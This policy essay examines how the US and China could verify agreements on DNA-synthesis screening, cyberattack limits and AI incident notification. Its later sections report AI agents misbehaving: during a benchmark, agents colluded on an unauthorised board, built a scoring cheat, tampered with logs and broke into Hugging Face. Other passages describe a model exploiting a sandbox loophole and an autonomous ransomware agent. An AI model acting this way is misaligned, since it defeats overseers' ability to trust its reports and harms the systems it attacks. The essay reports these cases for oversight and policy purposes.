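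China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's count, but no national rule that makes them screen orders. Two of the largest Chinese providers, BGI and GenScript, take part in a voluntary international scheme. China's Biosecurity Law sorts research into three risk levels and requires buyers to register certain equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026) ("Key points of biosecurity and human genetic resources compliance in China"). Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban the export of certain technology for modifying pathogens, as National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports. That ban would not make companies check who is buying DNA.

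### Auditing with test orders

A foreign government cannot tell from a law whether companies follow it, but an auditor can test them. The auditor orders a harmless sequence that should trigger a warning and sees whether the company asks questions. The Senate bill would provide for audits and this kind of adversarial testing, according to AEI. The Guardian ran roughly this test in 2006, and a British company posted a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA to the paper's reporter.

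The less often a company misses suspicious orders, the more test orders auditors need to expose a failure. If a company misses 10% of suspicious orders, 30 tests have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it misses 2%, the chance falls to 45%, and auditors need about 150 tests to raise it to 95%. They would also have to test small companies as thoroughly as large ones, because a terrorist would look for the company with the weakest screening.

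The United States and China could let each other place test orders, or give the job to a neutral organisation such as IBBIS, a Swiss-based group that develops screening tools. They would need to agree on the tests beforehand, so that the police did not mistake one for a plot. Auditors could deposit a hash of each planned order with both governments and reveal the details if somebody raised an alarm. The orders would have to come from ordinary-looking customers, since a company that recognised the auditors could screen only their orders.

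Test orders show whether a company screens now. To trace a dangerous order that got through, investigators would need old records, which the June letter also asked companies to keep, according to techyes (2026). But in *Tsingke Unveils 'Zero-Contact' Gene Synthesis to Safeguard Core Genetic Sequences* (2026), the Chinese provider Tsingke Biotech advertises "untraceable synthesis" on equipment that automatically clears its operation logs to protect customers' designs. An agreement would have to require companies to keep sealed records that investigators could open after an outbreak.

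### Governments and terrorists

Screening DNA orders would do little to stop a government, which can make its own DNA or order a company to ignore a warning. Measures against secret state programmes are poorly suited to catching a small group, because it does not declare its laboratory or import growth medium by the tonne.

| Measure | Against a government | Against terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared laboratories | Make large plants risky to use as cover | Little direct help |
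| AI analysis of trade and publications | May point to a large programme | Small purchases are hard to notice |
| Outbreak investigation | Can expose an accident or attack, if investigators get access | Can help trace the source, usually with the host's help |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little help | Blocks one of the easier routes |
| Safeguards in AI models | Little help, since a state can use its own models | Make expert help harder to get, except from unprotected models |

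Screening also needs less verification than a ban on state weapons. ChinaTalk argues that each country benefits from screening its own companies' orders even if the other does nothing, because neither wants a pandemic to start on its territory. A government gains almost nothing by cheating, so the main danger is neglect. The two countries could start by reporting how many orders their companies screen and how many they send for human review. Screening has some support on both sides. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, both non-governmental, have jointly called for mandatory screening of orders and customers to keep modern biology from non-state actors.

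A terrorist may work for a government. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though a panel of scientists later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the germs and the training, and would have passed any check on customers.

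## Can countries agree on limits to cyberattacks that they can check?

Cyber weapons are even harder to count than germs. A cyber weapon is mostly code that exploits a flaw in software, and its owner can copy it in a second and delete it before an inspector arrives. Showing the code to anyone also risks making it useless, because defenders who learn of the flaw can fix it.

For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue that broke into Windows computers. No inspector could have certified that the NSA held the only copy. Somebody stole the tool, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published its code in April 2017, the month after Microsoft issued a fix. In May the code helped to spread WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in British hospitals and that the American and British governments blame on North Korea.

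Spying and attacking also begin with the same access to a network. Hackers entered the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies months before December 2015, when they cut off power to about 225,000 customers. An inspector who found them before then could not have told whether they planned to read documents or cause a blackout.

The promises that countries can still check are about the targets and effects of cyberattacks. If a government promises not to shut down hospitals, a shutdown is hard to hide. Checking the promise then depends on attribution, or establishing who carried out the attack, which is only possible after the damage is done.

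### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In Washington on 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", as quoted by Conventus Law (2015).

Because of the condition about intent, the promise did not cover ordinary spying. A Chinese agency could steal fighter jet plans for China's air force without breaking the promise, but not to help a company build airliners. To prove a breach, American investigators would have to trace the stolen plans to whoever used them in China.

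China had publicly denied being behind the hacking, so there was no declaration to check against. Obama was wary and asked at the press conference whether action would follow the words, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported.

The best public measurement of what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, a private American security firm. It examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)).

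The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, which makes it hard to credit the promise. FireEye offers other explanations. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security firms had been exposing Chinese operations publicly since 2013. The United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's account, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

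Some hackers may have changed targets instead of stopping. Gadgets 360's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* (2016) reported that a researcher at the Russian firm Kaspersky saw a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups whose tools relied on Chinese characters.

Other intrusions may have become harder to see. FireEye mostly sees its own customers' networks and acknowledges that its view varies by region. Suppose the true number of intrusions fell from 700 a month to 200, and the share FireEye detected fell from 10% to 2.5%. Its count would fall from 70 to 5, a drop of 93%, although the true number had fallen by 71%. The evidence for a decline is good, but nobody outside the hacking groups knows how large it was.

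Individual cases were harder to judge than the trend. After the promise, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. One collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, and FireEye notes that such software could have military or commercial uses. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four semiconductor firms, but the investigators did not see any data being taken. Neither case clearly violates the promise as worded.

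In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of fabricating facts and said the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. The agreement had no neutral body to judge the dispute.

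Intelligence agencies and private firms could follow the general trend and sometimes gather enough evidence for criminal charges, but they could not determine whether China had kept its promise. Before 2015, China could answer complaints by saying that all governments spy. The promise at least gave the United States a rule to cite that Xi had accepted, though it is doubtful that the rule restrained anyone without the threat of sanctions.

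### The United Nations norms

In the same year, a UN group of government experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The group's report (United Nations, 2015) recommends that states not damage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity and water systems the public depends on, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. States also should not harm the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks in other countries, or use their own teams for attacks.

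The infrastructure norm has large gaps. Its full text, in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or impairs its use. It therefore does not cover an intruder who stays in a power company's network without damaging it or impairing its use, or a wartime attack on a power station that international law allows. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, according to the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025).

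In 2015, United Nations experts cautioned that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. This is sensible, since hackers routinely attack through machines they have taken over in other countries. But the experts' report does not specify what evidence would be enough.

UN members discussed the norms again from 2021 to 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent forum. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes it as the first permanent UN body to consider cyber security between states. According to Digital Watch, many delegations were disappointed that the final report dropped a voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice.

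The forum, called the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian source. At an organisational meeting in March, Russia had also insisted that all decisions be made by consensus (Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*). Under that rule, a government accused of an attack could block any finding against itself, so the forum is badly placed to judge whether anyone has broken the norms. It may still help governments agree on what the norms mean.

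### Hospitals, power grids and nuclear command

Some proposals would put a short list of targets off limits. In June 2021 Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that Washington wanted to protect from attack. Scholars have suggested starting with nuclear command systems. How well a government could check such promises depends on the target.

| Target | Visible sign of a breach | Main gap |
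|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Locked records, cancelled operations | Many attackers are criminals |
| Power grids | Blackouts | Intruders may wait inside until a war |
| Nuclear command | Probably none | The victim would keep the intrusion secret |

Governments could most easily agree not to attack hospitals, because such attacks bring little military benefit. For the same reason, the promise would prohibit something most governments have little wish to do.

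Power grids matter more in a war. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a group they call Volt Typhoon, which they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for spying. China denies involvement, and a Chinese government cybersecurity centre has called Volt Typhoon an American invention. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting that the American side took as an indirect admission of involvement, linked to US support for Taiwan.

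If the American account is right, China can cause blackouts but has not yet broken a promise not to cause them. A stronger rule would ban entering a grid's networks at all. This would at least be clearer, because defenders who found an intruder would not have to guess the intruder's plans. But armed forces prepare for war by gaining such access, and the United States may be no more willing than China to give it up. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's grid, which Trump denied.

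A rule limited to power grids would also leave out much of what worries Washington, such as China's intrusions into American telephone networks, which look more like ordinary spying. IBTimes UK's *UK Withholds Communications Guidance, Raising Fears Amid £210m Cybersecurity Push* calls these intrusions extensive.

Governments that accuse someone of a cyberattack increasingly do so jointly. In August 2025 agencies from 13 nations accused three Chinese technology companies of attacking critical networks for the Chinese state, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record online attacks*. Britain and members of the European Union blame Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 that could have cut power to 500,000 people (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). A joint accusation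 is harder to dismiss than one from a single country, and the accusers can share the burden of imposing any penalty. But it still comes from one side, so it mostly convinces governments that already trust the accusers.

Cyber intrusions are most dangerous when they reach nuclear command systems. A spy looking for signs of a coming attack may look the same as a saboteur trying to block the order to fire. A leader who learned of the intrusion during a crisis might launch missiles early, fearing that they would soon be out of his or her control. A promise to leave these systems alone would therefore have to ban entry as well as damage. Verifying that promise would be almost impossible, because the victim would not want to reveal a weakness in its nuclear forces. Some warning satellites also serve conventional forces, which makes them tempting targets. Each country still has a selfish reason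 to comply, since its hackers could panic the other side into launching missiles at its cities.

### What AI changed in 2026

People outside government can now carry out more attacks by themselves. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were misusing penetration-testing tools, programs that let an organisation attack its own network to find weak spots. They combined these tools with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that some of the tools are free to download.

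The attackers relied on old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and used no new flaws. AI let them search for these weaknesses faster, more persistently and at low cost. Some of the attacks breached systems or knocked services offline.

Attackers who use AI can still make mistakes. In July 2026, researchers described JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent locked a victim's files and demanded payment. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds. But it locked the files in a way that nobody could undo, and the bitcoin address it gave for payment may have been made up. An expert at the security firm Sysdig thought that somebody with no ransomware skills could run a similar operation.

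AI agents weaken some of the clues investigators use to identify attackers. FireEye looked at a group's skill and resources, its distinctive tools, its working hours, the language settings in its code and its choice of victims. An agent can work through the night and write code without a Chinese or Russian programmer's habits. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. Russian state hackers are also adapting open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, so a criminal and an intelligence agency may use nearly the same software.

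Investigators can still use other clues, including the choice of victims, payments, intercepted messages and informants. If the attacker used a model hosted by a company, that company may also have a record of the attacker's requests, a kind of record investigators never had of a human hacker's thoughts. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record of those requests with anyone else.

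Attribution of cyberattacks has not broken down so far. In 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was dealing with four nationally significant incidents a week and traced most of them to foreign governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Investigators spend a lot of time on such cases, but if AI multiplies smaller attacks, there may be too few investigators to examine each one.

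An agent may also attack without orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Investigators could then identify the company and even the computer responsible without learning anything about what a government intended. Both the 2015 promise and the UN norms cover what governments do or "knowingly" support, so an attack that no official knew about would not break them.

### A promise to police attackers at home

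In the 2015 agreement, each country also promised to respond promptly to the other's requests for help against cybercriminals and to act against malicious activity coming from its own territory, according to the fact sheet in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

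Negotiators should treat a promise to police attackers separately from a promise not to attack, because a failure to police them can be easier to detect. If a government does nothing when another country asks for help, that country can see this for itself, whereas a government that orders its own hackers to attack will try to hide the order.

Suppose the United States sends China the addresses of 100 computers that are attacking American hospitals. If 80 stop within two days and 20 are still attacking a month later, the United States can measure China's response without having to prove who was behind the attacks. The measure is imperfect because hackers can move to new machines. The requests also make it harder for China to plead ignorance, since it can hardly say it did not know about a group after three warnings. That matters because the groups FireEye tracked included contractors, patriotic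 volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers, and it was often unclear how far the state directed them.

The same approach would work for an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack. A government could promise to make the company stop the agent within hours of a warning and preserve its records. It could also promise to shut down illegal resellers of access to AI models. Neither promise would stop someone from running an open model at home, though police could still act on a warning about the attack.

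A request for help reveals what the victim has noticed, and a dishonest government could tell the hackers or recruit them. Cooperation may also end when relations worsen. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware group REvil at American request, but it invaded Ukraine the next month and the cooperation soon collapsed.

### Why governments hesitate to share flaws

Governments could also promise to tell each other about serious flaws that AI discovers. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments on the internet secret. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal. They are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

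Three days earlier the NSA had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist future quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for these methods. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that the NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use but gave no specifics.

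The details would help both defenders and attackers. If the weaknesses are serious enough, anyone who knows them could read other people's messages until those people switch to the new methods, and Britain's timetable for switching runs to 2035. Telling Beijing might therefore expose American networks as well as help protect Chinese ones. Keeping quiet might also help American spies, and Chinese officials will surely suspect that motive even if it played no part in the decision.

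Secrecy may not last, because laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, according to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies argue that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA seems to have been less sure, since it asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

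One way around the problem is to share the fix but keep the flaw secret. The NSA's advice was public, so Chinese officials could follow it too. But they would have to take the warning largely on trust. China has also been developing its own post-quantum standards, which the companies' assurance does not cover.

A government could make its warning more convincing without revealing its method. The rival would encrypt a random message with the suspect algorithm, and the government would send back the original text. This would work only if the flaw were serious enough to let the government decrypt real messages, and the public does not know whether it is in this case. The rival's mathematicians would also learn exactly which algorithm to study.

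## How would countries warn each other of an AI emergency?

If a company lost control of an AI agent, its government could warn a rival without revealing a secret flaw or accepting any limit on its own models. It would only need to give timely notice of what had gone wrong. But a promise to do so is hard to rely on unless it specifies what triggers a warning, how soon it must be sent, who sends and receives it, what it must contain, what the sender may keep secret, and whether the other side must reply. Governments have already settled these terms for warnings about nuclear weapons, reactors and epidemics.

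### What older agreements require

The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow settled only who would send and receive messages, and neither government promised to send any. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger, as Lawfare recounts. The hotline linked the two capitals by teleprinter rather than telephone, and operators tested it every hour.

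The hotline still proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading that way were only going to investigate.

In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They made the same promise about unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. The agreement is a good model for AI because it covers events that the government giving the warning does not yet understand. But each government judged for itself whether an incident could lead to war and so had to be reported.

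In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where duty officers work around the clock and exchange messages in agreed formats. Most messages are routine notices about missile launches or movements of weapons. New START alone produced more than 25,000 notifications. These routine notices keep the officers in practice, and a new notice is less alarming if it resembles earlier ones.

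A warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Moscow in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the news did not reach Russia's radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. An AI warning would have to reach the people who defend networks, not just a ministry.

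The Chernobyl nuclear accident led to an international convention on early notification. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Governments had adopted the convention by September. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add the cause, measurements and likely course as it learns them. It can provide some information in confidence, and it must respond promptly to requests for more. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

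The International Health Regulations do set a deadline. Governments revised them in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of the disease SARS. Health officials ask four questions about an outbreak:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

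If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks about it, the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. China provided information on 3 January, and because there was a deadline, outsiders could measure how late the reply was.

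### Calls between Washington and Beijing

In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

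The United States and China now have several direct lines. Their defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, and the 2015 cyber commitment included a hotline for problems in handling requests for help. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused the call and later said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere.

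The defence telephone link was working in 2023, but one side has to ask for a call and the other decides whether to take it, so refusing is an easy way to protest. Chinese officials may also not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position, which is least likely in the first few hours. China also objects that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to its coast, and some Chinese officials have compared the lines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

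The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI accidents, because an American company gains nothing from losing control of its agents near a Chinese network. The other two problems remain. One remedy is to separate acknowledging a warning from discussing it. A duty officer could confirm within an hour that a warning had arrived, without consulting senior officials about its content.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

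On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, Stanciuc reported. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The next day he called it an "incident line" and said the two sides would then discuss protocols for the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that he also wanted the protocols to cover non-state biological threats and the line to carry "constant communications".

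Both governments confirmed the channel six days after the proposal but did not define an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. He also asked who would staff each end of the channel.

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In September, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* had suggested a wider scope that included warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world.

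A rule that covers "each country's own models" would be hard to apply. If a company in Brazil downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 and loses control of it, the Chinese government may know nothing about the accident, even though the model is Chinese. If a criminal in Shanghai uses an American model through an illegal reseller, the US government may have the records even though the suspect is in China. A simpler rule would require each government to report what it learns about systems that run on its territory or that its companies operate.

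It is also unclear who would answer the line. If the trade officials who negotiated it also ran it, China could stop answering during a trade dispute. If an AI agent broke into a military network, the United States might report it both through this line and under the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, and would need to keep the two accounts consistent.

### Proposals for the channel

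The experts VOA interviewed described different triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one that would apply when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier and far more frequent warnings than Chan's, which might produce one only after the hospital had already noticed the attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would send incidents that affect nuclear command directly to the two leaders.

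Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a standing US-China body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence communication lines would handle military AI incidents in the physical world. The main advantage is that the same people would also meet when there was no emergency, as American and Chinese officers do in their talks on safety at sea. But it is the most elaborate design, and Beijing has suspended the maritime talks before.

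*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, likewise argues that the two capitals need "a habit of talking". The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for preventing or containing conflict. Such a system would matter if an AI agent had knocked out the networks needed to send a warning, but it would not have helped in 2023, when China refused the call.

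Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for a dedicated line less than a month after the Geneva talks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends starting with a working group that shares information that neither side would lose much by disclosing, and bringing in outside experts because both governments are still recruiting their own. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, as reported by The Straits Times, says the countries need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) would go much further than warnings and have the countries share AI research.

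Even some opponents of AI treaties accept a crisis line. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a crisis line would not constrain American AI development, but warns against letting the talks move towards enforceable limits. The first claim is true of a line that officials may use or ignore. A duty to notify other countries within 24 hours would constrain companies a little, because the government would first have to make them report to it.

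### What companies have to tell their own governments

No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"). Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House's accord on superintelligence with AI companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, a separate body that can only make recommendations, is working on ways to report breaches and hacks to the government.

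Some US states have reporting laws. California's took effect in January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and hurt nobody, so a company could argue that it did not have to report a similar break-in. Even if it did have to report it, the federal government might not find out for two weeks.

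China has shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. But these rules seem to be written for damage to networks in China and may not cover a Chinese AI agent that breaks into a company abroad. Lee and Hedlin report that China's internet regulator has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protections against loss of control. But some of the agencies that share responsibility lack technical staff, and the research institutes that employ many of the specialists cannot demand a company's internal logs.

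China will probably have incidents of its own to report. The American firm Frontier Security says the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports this and calls for direct channels between companies and researchers as well as governments. Engineers could exchange details much faster than ministries, but they would need legal permission, because Chinese rules from 2021 generally forbid disclosing unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

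Companies may also keep quiet because a report can be used against them. Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's management and has rejected AI developers' requests for legal immunity. Holding companies responsible encourages them to prevent accidents, but also to hide them. American aviation has partly solved this problem by allowing pilots to report their own unintentional violations to a programme run by NASA. Those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies could remain liable for the damage an accident causes but face a much heavier penalty for concealing the accident.

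### Testing a rule on the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research examined what happened between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

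A sample rule could adapt the four questions from the health regulations:

- Has the system caused serious harm, or could it soon?
- Did it act without authorisation?
- Could it affect computers in the other country?
- Could the other government mistake it for an attack?

A country would have to give notice if the answer to both questions was yes. The agents clearly acted without authorisation, and they could probably have affected China too, because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese users download them. The United States would therefore have had to notify Beijing, even though the victim was an American company. The 1971 wording would not have required this, because the break-in could not plausibly have risked a nuclear war.

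The table shows a possible timetable, which starts when an OpenAI engineer confirms that the agents have entered Hugging Face's systems.

| Hours | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI | Confirms the break-in |
| 6 | OpenAI | Reports it to a US duty office |
| 24 | United States | Notifies a Chinese duty office |
| 25 | China | Confirms that the notice has arrived |
| 72 | United States | Sends an update with corrections |

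If the engineer confirmed the break-in at noon on 13 July, Beijing would hear by noon on 14 July, a week after the start of the period that METR examined. Agents that tamper with logs can delay confirmation longer. Counting the deadline from the first suspicion would solve this but produce many false alarms. The health regulations give officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify. Because AI agents can attack many more systems in those three days, negotiators might prefer 12 hours to assess and 6 to notify.

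The first notice could fit on half a page. It would state when the incident began, which systems the agents had broken into, whether the agents were still running and whether any official had ordered the attack. It would also list the internet addresses they had used, so that Chinese companies could block them, and give the phone number of an engineer who could answer questions. Washington could withhold the model's weights, details of its abilities and the design of the test environment.

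It is harder to decide whether to share the software flaws that the agents exploited. If Chinese networks had the same flaws, Beijing would need to know about them to defend itself, but could also use them against American networks. The rule could let the United States withhold a flaw until the software's maker had issued a fix.

The notice would probably get something wrong. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR later found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. The form should therefore separate facts from guesses. An honest mistake should not count as a violation, because lawyers would otherwise hold up the warning until it was too late to be useful.

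### False alarms, lies and threats

The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A duty office could easily read one notice a week, but it could not properly read 50 a day and might miss a serious one. The countries could report minor incidents in a monthly list and keep the urgent line for those that were still spreading or might look like an attack.

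A government could also attack deliberately and then blame a rogue AI agent. The more often an attacker would tell that lie, the less the receiver should believe a notice that an intrusion was accidental. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion from the United States is deliberate. If the United States would always report a real accident, and would falsely claim one after half of its deliberate attacks, a notice should lower their estimate to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If it would lie after every deliberate attack, their estimate should stay at 30%.

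The rule should therefore make it harder to pass off an attack as an accident. It could require the sender to name a time by which the AI agent would stop, preserve the agent's logs and accept a review afterwards. If the agent continued past that time, or hit only radar stations, the claim of an accident would soon look weak. Meanwhile, the receiver should keep defending its network. Each message would also need a cryptographic signature, because somebody could now fake an official's voice well enough to send a false warning.

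An honest warning can sound like a threat. If one government tells another, "One of our models can get into your power grid and we're not sure we can stop it," the message could be read as a warning or as blackmail. This confusion is more likely if governments use the same line for warnings and threats. In October 2016, American officials used the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. A line for AI emergencies would be easier to trust if it carried only incident notices in a fixed format, with no demands, and if leaders made their threats elsewhere.

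### Discovering later that a government kept quiet

Sweden's instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident within two days because radiation crosses borders. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company may leave traces in the company's logs that investigators could later follow back to a laboratory. An agent that escapes from one part of a laboratory's network to another may leave no evidence outside the building. Other countries would then depend on whistleblowers, intelligence or the laboratory's own disclosures.

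Independent investigators can help if the company gives them access. Three people from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact information from their report, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and give outside researchers a role in investigating the worst ones. Those logs would also help establish when a company first knew about an incident.

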